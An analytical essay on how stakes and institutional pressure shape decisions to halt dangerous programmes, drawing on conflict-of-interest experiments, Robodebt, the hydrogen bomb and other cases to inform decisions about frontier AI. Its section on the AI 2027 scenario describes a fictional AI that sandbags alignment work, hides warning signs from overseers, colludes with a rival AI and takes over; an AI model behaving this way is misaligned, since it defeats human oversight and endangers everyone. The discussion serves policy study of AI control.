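A decision-maker with no stake may still depend on advisers who have one, and a stake can shift an adviser's judgement without any dishonesty. In a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, pairs of students negotiated over a lawsuit about a road accident. Everyone read the same case file and could earn a bonus by correctly predicting what a real judge had awarded. Among pairs who learned which side they were on before reading the file, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with only 6 per cent of those who learned it afterwards. Knowing their side apparently changed how students read the evidence, despite the bonus for accuracy.

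Disclosure, the usual remedy, can backfire. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested it in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants saw jars of coins briefly and from a distance, then estimated the coins' value with advice from someone who had looked more closely. All the estimators earned more for accuracy, as did some advisers, but other advisers earned more when the estimate was too high.

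| What the adviser earned money for | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | about $16 | about $14 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosing their conflict of interest made the advisers exaggerate more. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but by too little, and they made less accurate estimates and earned less money than those who did not know. The experimenters suggested that advisers may feel free to exaggerate once they have given a warning, or may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect.

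Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict. In experiments that Sunita Sah and Loewenstein published in 2014, advisers who would have to disclose a conflict often avoided it, and gave better advice as a result. This suggests that a president or chief executive would do better to find an adviser who has no shares than to learn about the shares an adviser has. Leaders also can't tell from a list of investments how far to discount the advice.

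### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows what can happen when stopping a project would expose the people in charge. The Department of Human Services compared the income that welfare recipients declared each fortnight with the yearly income that their employers reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the system spread the yearly income evenly over the period it covered and issued a demand to repay any benefits the person seemed not to have been entitled to.

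The arithmetic was wrong for anyone whose income varied. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost the job, and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging made this person appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. The law based benefits on actual fortnightly income, so averaging alone could not prove a debt.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated how the scheme had lasted so long. Its overview, in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes repeated warnings.

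| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services doubted that averaging fitted the law | The plan went forward |
| February 2015 | A brief told two ministers that the plan would need new legislation | The proposal that went to the cabinet in March said it needed none, and did not mention averaging |
| 2015 | Only about 40 per cent of people in pilots made contact | Full launch in September 2016, without a proper evaluation |
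| December 2016 to January 2017 | Press reports and welfare groups described false debts | Ministers defended the scheme, and a government lawyer wrote advice supporting averaging "as a last resort" |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice said that averaging was not permissible | Nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that averaging alone could not establish a debt | In November the government stopped raising debts on that basis alone |

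A former director at Social Services called the early legal advice "black and white", according to SBS. Staff lower down objected too. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes a manager who complained in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts. A director shared her concern but felt there was too little time to hold the proposal back. Some staff who objected felt silenced and left the public service.

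The people who carried on with Robodebt had a stake in it. Ministers had promised savings, and the government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* shows that managers measured success by reviews completed and money saved, and that senior public servants worked under intense pressure. Anna Fredericks, a lawyer at Social Services, told the commission that outside legal advice would have fundamentally changed or stopped the scheme, and that people had feared "reputational damage" to the government and the departments (The New Daily's *Robodebt advice would cause damage* (2023)).

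These stakes grew with time. In early 2015, a manager who stopped the plan would have given up some promised savings. By 2017, stopping it meant admitting that the government had been demanding money unlawfully and that someone had allowed it. Holmes concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017. At the end of that January, about 99,000 people had debts based on averaging. The government eventually refunded some 381,000 people, so most of the harm probably came after that.

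The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, was looking into the scheme at the time. Social Services at first gave his office the new advice but not the 2014 advice. When he pressed for earlier advice, senior staff gave him the 2014 advice along with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. In April 2017 he reported that the scheme's rules followed the law. Ministers cited his report for years afterwards, an example of what Hood describes as pointing to a procedure.

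The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in March 2026 that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), concluded that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services in 2015, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission reasoned that Wilson could expect severe censure at best if the illegality and her part in it came out. Her lawyers argued that she believed the plan had changed and that she had little time to check the reply to the Ombudsman. The commission rejected both arguments but did not recommend prosecution, because much of its evidence would be inadmissible at trial.

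The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four of corruption, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. The Royal Commission had found that he failed to make sure the cabinet knew what the plan involved and that it was lawful. The anti-corruption commission accepted that he had relied on paperwork, part of a batch of 51 proposals, in which departments said no new law was needed. It added that a minister who suspected a deception would have had a strong political reason to expose it, since it would probably come out anyway. An interest in avoiding blame is weak evidence of motive on its own, because it could lead one person to cover up a deception and another to expose it.

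The robodebt scheme was meant to save money, but the Royal Commission estimated that it cost A$971 million to run, suspend and wind back, and saved only A$406 million. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese read out those figures in *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The government also refunded A$746 million and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026. With that settlement, repayments and compensation came to A$2.4 billion, according to Reuters' *Australia agrees to record 309m payout to victims* (2025). The Royal Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

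Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and a court could eventually rule it unlawful. A decision-maker who has doubts about a frontier model may never get such a clear answer, which makes it easier to keep explaining the doubts away.

### Shares, investments and waivers

Many people who influence decisions about AI own part of the industry. Staff at the leading companies receive much of their pay in shares. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. A shareholder's payoffs resemble those of the official who gains 10 and loses 20. The share price can rise many times over but cannot fall below zero, so the shareholder bears only a small part of the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone. Shares still give staff some reason to be careful, because a serious accident could wipe out their savings.

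Executives differ in how much they stand to gain from releasing an AI system. Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, although he had invested in companies that did business with it. One was Reddit, which agreed in 2024 to supply OpenAI with data. OpenAI said that another executive had led that deal and that its independent directors had approved it. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that he and Anthropic's other founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. That pledge reduces how much money they would keep from a release, but it doesn't cover the influence and prestige that come with running a leading company.

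David Sacks is the best-documented case among the president's advisers. He co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures and is a partner there. According to Reuters' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*, he served as the White House's AI and crypto adviser as a special government employee, a status limited to 130 days of work a year. US law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their finances, but the government can waive the bar if it judges the interest too small to affect their work. Sacks received waivers for both AI and crypto in 2025, after he and his firm sold or began to sell some of their holdings.

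The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that he still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, accuses him in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) of steering policy to benefit the industry. In September he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

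Sacks's record doesn't reveal whether his investments influenced his advice. He has mostly opposed restrictions, as one would expect of someone with broad investments in AI, but many people without such investments hold the same views, and he publicly defended the order that took Anthropic's models off the market in June. The waivers still leave a practical problem, because a president who hears from Sacks that a danger is exaggerated cannot easily tell how much to discount his opinion, and the coin experiment suggests most people would discount it too little.

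Company investors also advise officials without holding any government post. Amazon warned the government about Fable 5 in June, though its stake in Anthropic, taken alone, would have given it a reason to keep quiet. Barring everyone with a financial interest would have excluded that warning and much of the available expertise. Officials can take facts from such people and check them, but let someone without a financial interest judge what to do.

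### What dissent costs

A person who warns about a danger bears most of the burden of doing so, while everyone shares the benefit. People paid in shares have more to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, said that he gave up equity to remain free to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. In its departure papers, OpenAI had threatened to take back shares that former staff had already earned unless they signed a promise not to disparage the company. After the terms became public, Altman apologised, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and dropped the condition.

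Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years working on pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic. He said publicly that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*). He left without any Anthropic shares, because staff had to stay six months before they owned any and he had been there for four (Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*).

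Given the timing, Coxon had no Anthropic shares that could rise, so the common suspicion that frightening statements about AI are a way of advertising it does not fit his case. His forecast could still be wrong, and his evidence about the company was more limited than his statement suggested. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he feared what it might do as the pressure grew. Anthropic had recently said it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

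Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of this but did not resign. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best and that its current models posed little risk. His speaking out while employed there suggests that Anthropic tolerated at least this much public dissent, though a senior researcher can probably risk more than a new one.

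OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the review of the Hugging Face intrusion. He wrote that managers told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job" and believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said managers told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)).

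OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out, and did not say which information or policies it meant, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a letter of 8 October, before OpenAI's statement, the researchers told the company's safety oversight groups that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

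Both accounts could be partly true. An evaluator needs confidential information to do its work, so a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing something useful for safety, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. Each side also has an interest in its own version, because the researchers need to protect their reputations and OpenAI needs customers and regulators to believe that it welcomes bad news. Outsiders can't settle the matter without seeing the policies and what the three shared.

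Who is right about the dismissals matters less for their effect on other staff. Wang wrote that the message to colleagues was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". OpenAI may not have intended that message, but staff who do not know which conversations led to the dismissals have a reason to avoid any like them. The most worried researchers may also leave, as several did in 2024. A chief executive who then hears few objections could easily mistake the silence for agreement.

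## What do earlier decisions about dangerous technology, and simulated ones about AI, show?

The US government has several times had to decide whether to start, pause or end a dangerous programme that it owned or funded. Historians can now read many of the once-secret papers behind the older decisions and see what advisers told the decision-maker and what the advisers left out. Outsiders can rarely see this for the AI decisions of 2026.

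| Decision | Main case for going on | Main case for stopping | Choice | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | The Soviet Union might build one first | It could destroy whole cities and had no other use | Truman went ahead | First US test in 1952, first Soviet test in 1953 |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | The US might need to retaliate in kind | Nuclear weapons already deterred an attack | Nixon ended offensive work | The US destroyed its stocks, and a treaty followed |
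| Research on more dangerous viruses, 2014 | It might give warning of a pandemic | An accident might start one | The Obama administration paused new funding | Funding resumed in 2017 with an extra review |
| Total Information Awareness, 2003 | It might find terrorists before they attacked | It would search the records of innocent people | Congress ended the funding | Parts continued in intelligence agencies |

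### The hydrogen bomb

In September 1949 President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, years earlier than most Americans had expected. Some physicists and members of Congress wanted to respond with a far larger weapon, the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. It would use an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. Adding more deuterium would make the explosion bigger, limited only by what an aircraft or ship could carry.

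The Atomic Energy Commission, a board of five civilians, was in charge of building nuclear weapons. It asked its scientific advisers, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to begin an "all-out" effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) met at the end of October, and none of the eight members present would endorse one, though they thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Nobody could find out whether a design worked without building and exploding it, so there was no simple test to run before deciding.

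The advisers objected to the Super because using it would mean slaughtering civilians on a vast scale, and because they thought America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union built a Super first. But in the same report they recommended more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. Six of them wanted an unconditional promise not to build the Super. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted other countries to join the promise, and thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke it.

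The commissioners split three to two. In November 1949 their chairman, David Lilienthal, sent Truman both positions (*Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs, Foreign Economic Policy*). Lilienthal and two colleagues advised against developing the bomb "at this time". Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control, and to develop it if that failed and the Defense Department agreed.

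Commissioners on both sides based their arguments on how little they knew. Dean thought it a mistake to renounce a weapon before anyone had properly judged its military value. Henry Smyth, who voted against, pointed out that a refusal is easier to reverse than an order to go ahead at full speed. Smyth's argument is stronger if waiting does little harm, for the same reason that an owner might leave wild land undeveloped until more is known. The harm from waiting depended on how far the Soviet programme had got, and the commissioners could say only that the Soviet Union could probably build the bomb in about the same time as the United States.

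Most of the pressure to go ahead came from the Defense Department and from Brien McMahon, the senator who chaired Congress's committee on atomic energy. *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes McMahon reading the scientists' report aloud to his colleagues, which took several hours because they kept interrupting. McMahon later said that Oppenheimer and the others had gone far beyond their competence by objecting on moral and political grounds. Hewlett and Duncan partly agree, writing that the scientists lost their protection as technical advisers by raising such objections and exposed themselves to political attack. But physics could not settle whether the country should have the weapon, so advisers who kept to physics would have left the main question to others.

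The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were more moderate than McMahon. In January they wrote that they saw no need for a "crash" programme, but they wanted to find out at once whether the bomb was possible and to do some planning for production. Most of their paper was a critique of the scientists' advice. Lilienthal asked permission to show it to Oppenheimer, but Truman regarded it as confidential advice to himself, so the scientists never had a chance to answer it.

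Truman had asked Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson for a recommendation. Acheson's aide Gordon Arneson drafted a compromise. The commission would find out whether the bomb could work, and Truman would put off any decision about producing it until officials had finished a full review of national policy. When the three met on 31 January 1950, Johnson asked to delete the clause that put off the production decision, and Acheson agreed. This bargain between agencies removed the most cautious part of the plan before the president saw it.

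Lilienthal said they should first ask whether the country relied too heavily on weapons of mass destruction. Acheson found little to disagree with but thought pressure from Congress had made delay impossible. The three then went to see Truman. According to Coffey's *Building the hydrogen bomb*, Lilienthal timed the meeting at seven minutes. Truman told them that the country should never use such weapons but that Soviet behaviour left him no choice. He added that they could have examined the question quietly if a senator had not talked about the bomb in public.

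The meeting was short, but it followed four months of argument, so its length alone does not show that the decision was careless. In a Truman Library interview decades later, Arneson recalled that Acheson had talked at length with Oppenheimer, Lilienthal and another opponent, the chemist James Conant, and "was not persuaded". He also said he, Acheson and their two closest colleagues on the matter all felt there was no real choice, because other countries would not hold back even if the United States did. The same belief leads companies to keep going in the race model.

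### How a study became a production programme

Truman's order on the hydrogen bomb was narrower than the public supposed. In *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, Truman (1950) told Lilienthal to determine whether the bomb was technically feasible. In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) said only that the Atomic Energy Commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. The next morning's *New York Times* headline, quoted in The New York Review of Books, was "TRUMAN ORDERS HYDROGEN BOMB BUILT".

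The headline became accurate in March, when Truman approved a recommendation to prepare for producing the bomb's materials in quantity, though no one yet knew how to make the bomb work. John Manley, an official who had helped with the commission's analysis, had anticipated this in December, when he asked Lilienthal whether the country could avoid building the weapon once it had decided to develop it.

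Acheson's department had the same worry. The policy review that Truman ordered on 31 January became the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. *NSC 68* repeated a question from the recommendation Truman had accepted, about whether a programme to determine feasibility would prejudge the "more fundamental decisions" to come. The review ended in April, about a month after Truman had approved the preparations for production.

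The deleted clause might have prevented this, though Truman could have changed his mind at any time. The case shows how a decision to study a technology can turn into a decision to build it. Preparing for production means building reactors, signing contracts and hiring staff, and an official who later wants to stop has to cancel all of that. An AI company is in a similar position if it keeps a model "for testing" while its engineers come to depend on it.

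Truman's order of January 1950 still stood when Foster, as acting defence secretary, cited it in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* to ask for a further expansion. By then the scientists Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller had found a design that worked. The first test, on 1 November 1952, was about twice as powerful as expected and roughly 500 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Time's *The H-Bomb Delay* dates the first Soviet hydrogen bomb to August 1953 and the first American one that an aircraft could drop to March 1954.

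Historians still disagree about who was right. Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, judged the scientists' opposition basically correct. He was not an obvious ally of theirs, having been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, which the government set up partly to satisfy Teller. He argued that the United States could have waited for clear signs of a Soviet hydrogen bomb and still caught up quickly, protected in the meantime by its large stock of atomic bombs. Coffey thinks the scientists' arguments could have made no real difference, because the Soviet Union would eventually have succeeded and the United States would then have followed.

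Both could be right. Coffey's argument suggests that restraint would not have prevented the hydrogen bomb from being built, but it does not show that a few years of restraint would have been dangerous, as Truman and Acheson feared.

### Biological weapons, 1969

The United States had developed germ weapons since the Second World War. In the spring of 1969 Melvin Laird, President Richard Nixon's defence secretary, asked for a review of the policy, and the National Security Council organised one across several departments. Criticism of chemical and biological weapons was growing at home and abroad. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, which summarises the review's documents, includes a warning from Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the American position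 remained unsettled.

The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep a biological capability, but Laird, their civilian superior, did not support them. Nixon's scientific advisers wanted to give up the weapons. Germs take days to make people ill, depend on the wind, and may spread to the side that released them, so a commander could not rely on them in battle.

In November Nixon renounced the use of all biological weapons. His order, in the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), limited the programme to defensive research, such as work on vaccines, and required the defence secretary to recommend what to do with the existing stocks. But it allowed whatever research into the "offensive aspects" of germs scientists needed to work out a defence.

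When Nixon renounced germ weapons, he gave up little that the armed forces valued. They kept their nuclear weapons, as well as chemical weapons for retaliation. His order also exempted tear gas and the herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam. No company owned the germ weapons, and nobody outside the government was waiting to buy them.

The United States lost little by renouncing germ weapons because it had better weapons. But secret American field trials had shown that germ weapons could kill on a huge scale, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. The article suggests that officials feared they would become a "poor man's atomic bomb", and that Nixon's renunciation was meant to persuade other countries, misleadingly, that such weapons were not worth having. If so, the United States had a selfish reason to stop as well as a moral one, because a country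 with overwhelming nuclear strength gains when nobody has a cheap alternative.

The United States mostly kept to its decision to give up biological weapons. The army destroyed its stocks by 1973, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, took effect in 1975. But a Senate investigation that year found that the Central Intelligence Agency still had about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, which it should have destroyed under a 1970 order extending the American ban to toxins. The Soviet Union, which had signed the convention, secretly built a far larger programme than the one the Americans had given up, and the treaty had no inspections that could have caught it.

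Nixon's choice was still sound, because America could deter an attack despite the Soviet programme. But it gives little support to the hope that one side's example will be enough to stop the other. It also offers limited encouragement about AI, because a company asked to give up its best model has no better one to use instead.

### The pause on virus funding, 2014–17

In 2011 two research teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters of such work said it could show which changes to watch for in wild viruses and help choose vaccines. Critics, including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, replied that a laboratory accident could start the kind of pandemic the work was meant to prevent, and that safer experiments could provide most of the same knowledge.

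The critics' case became stronger in 2014 after several accidents at government laboratories. At the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, dozens of staff may have been exposed to live anthrax, and a laboratory sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Neither accident involved a virus that scientists had deliberately made more dangerous, but both showed that even leading laboratories make basic mistakes. This mattered because the two sides had been arguing about how likely an accident was.

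On 17 October 2014 the White House announced a pause in new federal funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading between them through the air. Officials also asked researchers already funded for such work to stop voluntarily. Tests on naturally occurring viruses could continue unless the tests were likely to have the same effect, and an agency could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

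The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research, initially stopped 21 projects. It later exempted nearly half of them, five on flu and five on MERS. Many of the exemptions may have been justified, because some researchers had complained that the pause was holding up work on treatments for MERS, which was then killing people.

Experiments on bat coronaviruses were a harder case. In 2016 the institutes decided that the pause did not cover experiments planned by the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance and a laboratory in Wuhan, China, but required the researchers to stop and report if a combined virus grew more than ten times as fast as the original. The condition was clear, but officials depended on the researchers to tell them when it was met. In 2021 the institutes said that EcoHealth had failed to promptly report a result that met the condition, which EcoHealth disputed.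 The institutes also said that the viruses in those experiments were too different from the one that caused Covid-19 to have become it.

The pause had no fixed end date and was to last until the government adopted a new policy. Meanwhile, officials commissioned a long study of risks and benefits and consulted an expert advisory board. The institutes lifted the pause in December 2017, after three years and two months. From then on, a health department panel would review proposals to create enhanced viruses that might cause a pandemic. The questions it had to consider included whether the likely benefits justified the risks and whether researchers could answer the same question more safely with another method.

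The dispute continued after the pause. In 2019 *Science* reported that the panel had approved two flu projects without a public announcement, and critics objected that outsiders could not check its reasoning. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for this kind of dangerous research while officials wrote another policy.

The 2014 pause applied only to federal funding. A laboratory with private or foreign money could legally continue, though most of this research depended on the American government. AI companies raise their own money, so withholding federal funding would hardly slow them.

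### Total Information Awareness, 2003

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, began work on software to search huge collections of records for signs of terrorist plots. The records could include purchase, travel and medical data. John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser, ran the project and called it Total Information Awareness.

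The software was still at the research stage, and nobody knew whether it would work. One reason for doubt was that even very accurate software could flag far more innocent people than plotters. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 3,000 of 300 million people are plotting an attack, and that the software judges 99 per cent of people correctly. It would flag 2,970 plotters and about 3 million innocent people, roughly a thousand for every plotter. Supporters could answer that investigators would combine these flags with other evidence, but the investigators would then need to search even more private records.

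Newspaper columnists and civil liberties groups on both the left and the right began attacking the project in late 2002. Early in 2003 Congress demanded a report on it and restricted its use against Americans. DARPA changed the name to *Terrorism* Information Awareness. That summer Poindexter's office proposed a market in which traders could bet on events such as assassinations, and he resigned in the uproar that followed. In September Congress ended the project's funding and closed his office.

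The law made an exception for tools used in foreign intelligence, with details in a classified annex. In 2006 Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of the project's most important parts had moved to a research group at the National Security Agency, under the names "Topsail" and "Basketball". The people in Congress who wrote the exception had evidently intended something of the kind, so the agency did not simply defy them. But most of the public had heard that the project had ended.

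Congress had some success, since the plan for one system that would search Americans' private records lost its budget, director and office. But the techniques survived because another agency wanted them and could use them in secret. Anyone who stops an AI project by name faces the same problem unless the order also covers its weights, staff and methods.

### How far do these cases apply to AI?

In all four cases, people had to decide before anyone could show how great the danger was. Those who wanted to continue feared what an enemy or a disease would do during a delay. Much of the evidence came from people who would carry out the work, and outsiders could not see all of it. The same is true of most decisions about frontier models.

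The biggest difference between these earlier programmes and frontier AI is ownership. Truman could direct the hydrogen bomb programme by letter, and Congress could end Total Information Awareness by removing a line from a budget, because both were government programmes. Frontier models belong to private companies, so officials had to stretch export law to stop one in June 2026.

AI also develops much faster. Almost three years passed between Truman's order and the first test of a hydrogen bomb, and the virus pause lasted even longer. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and released a more powerful successor only seven weeks later. A three-year review of a frontier model would probably end long after the model had become obsolete. Officials would do better to spend that time on rules for whole classes of models, or to decide about each model much faster.

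The weapons programmes had nothing like the commercial demand for AI. The atomic energy commissioners told Truman that the hydrogen bomb had no apparent peacetime use, and no hospital depended on the germ weapons that the United States gave up in 1969. Hospitals and businesses were using Fable 5 within days of its release.

Physical obstacles also slowed the weapons programmes. In 1949 an official study estimated that producing even test quantities of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that the hydrogen bomb was thought to need, might require new reactors costing $150 million. The need for advanced chips is a similar obstacle to training a frontier model. Once the model is trained, though, a thief can copy its weights, which was never possible with a hydrogen bomb.

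Four chosen cases cannot establish a rule. All are American, involved federal money, and left a large public record because people argued about them. Programmes that officials quietly dropped, or quietly continued without trouble, are much harder to find. Nixon's stop mostly lasted and required giving up little, but it is only one example and stood out in other ways too, so it does not show that stops last when little is given up.

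A different choice of cases would also suggest different lessons. In 1974, leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments that combined genes from different species. They met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed on precautions under which most of the work could resume. Someone who began with Asilomar might conclude that scientists can pause their own field without a president's order, the opposite of what they would conclude from the hydrogen bomb.

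The cases are better used as a source of questions. The 1950 decision on the hydrogen bomb raises the question of whether anyone has removed an option from the paper before it reaches the decision-maker. Officials did this openly in 1950, in a meeting where an opponent was present. With Robodebt, the cabinet received a proposal that did not mention the method lawyers had doubted.

### The committee in AI 2027

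No government has yet had to decide whether to stop an AI system that might be deceiving everyone who works on it, but writers and game designers have tried to imagine that decision. The best-known attempt is *AI 2027*, a detailed story that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

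In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI systems to speed up its own research. By the autumn of 2027 its best system, Agent-4, does most of that research, and a Chinese competitor is about two months behind. OpenBrain's safety staff then find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned. Tests of its internal workings pick up thoughts about deception and takeover. Its alignment work also improves when researchers add random noise to the system, as though it had been deliberately doing that work badly. Someone leaks the concerns to the press, and a committee of company managers and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

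The safety staff argue that Agent-4 is about to design its own successor and, if misaligned, will make that successor loyal to itself. After that, nobody may be able to correct the mistake. Those who want to continue reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause could hand the lead to China. Both arguments are reasonable given what the committee knows. The scenario then has two endings.

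If the committee continues, OpenBrain makes some quick changes and the warning signs go away, but only because Agent-4 has learned to hide them. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5, whose advice is so useful that the committee comes to rely on it, including for judging whether Agent-5 itself is safe. The American and Chinese systems later use an apparent peace between the two countries to hide a deal they have made with each other. In 2030 the resulting AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

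If the committee slows down, OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate. Investigators question the copies separately, catch the system lying and shut it down. The company goes back to an older model, brings in outside researchers and builds new systems whose reasoning people can read. To protect the lead, the government gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American competitors. People survive and become rich, but the small committee gains enormous power over everyone else. AI 2027 says this ending is not a recommendation.

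The story is particularly useful for showing that a fix that removes the signs of a problem looks, at first, the same as a fix that removes the problem. The committee needs a test that can tell them apart, and in the slowdown ending it gets one by separating the copies. Real companies face a milder version of this difficulty when a model behaves better but also recognises more often that it is being tested.

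The story provides no evidence of how likely either ending is. Its writers chose to make Agent-4 misaligned, to have a pause reveal this, and to give the United States a long enough lead to pause. If Agent-4 had been aligned, or a Chinese competitor had been two weeks behind, the vote to slow down might have looked like a mistake. Several of the writers expected AI this powerful to arrive later than 2027.

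### What players do in Intelligence Rising

In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, teams act as governments and leading AI companies over several simulated years. The teams, rather than the game's designers, choose which technologies to develop, how much to spend on safety, and whether to negotiate, spy or break a promise. Facilitators decide the results, partly by rolling dice.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Alexander Saeri, reports lessons from 43 games played over four years. Teams often fell into a race, which made the simulated world less stable. Players also repeatedly reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. An unexpected crisis could change the course of a game, and so could weak cybersecurity, since a team that stole a rival's work did not have to spend years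 catching up. Companies and their own governments frequently wanted different things.

The observation about agreements is perhaps the most useful for a decision-maker. Players already believed that a common limit would help, but they had trouble keeping to one when they could not be sure that others were doing the same. The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" said the world lacked the tools to solve this problem.

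These findings are the impressions of people who ran the games, most of whom had helped design or develop them. The games were for training and exploration, so nobody randomly assigned teams to different rules to see what changed. Participants had usually chosen to attend a workshop on AI, and they knew that no one would die or lose a job if they took a risk. Some may have raced because it was more fun than pausing cautiously.

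The rules matter even more, because designers who assume that very powerful AI will arrive, and that teams which neglect safety may cause a catastrophe, will see races end badly. The race model makes similar assumptions, so its agreement with the games is not independent confirmation. The 43 games also had related rules, so they don't amount to 43 separate trials of the real world. Designers could learn more by changing one thing at a time. For example, they could give half the groups a reliable way to check on their rivals, then compare how long agreements lasted with and without it.

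## Which rules make the decision depend less on who is pressing?

A rule can weaken the effect of pressure by settling part of the decision before anyone knows which project the rule will affect, or by giving part of the decision to someone with less to gain. Either approach can fail if the people under pressure are free to rewrite the rule or choose who that person is.

### Who has to prove what

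A project's supporters usually have more money and staff than its critics. If the critics must prove that the project is dangerous, the supporters win whenever there is little evidence, as is often the case with a new technology. The usual remedy is to require the supporters to show that it is safe. But the burden of proof can shift back to the critics in a single evening, as it did before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger.

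Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets, which Morton Thiokol built for NASA. Rubber rings were supposed to seal the joint, but rubber stiffens in the cold.

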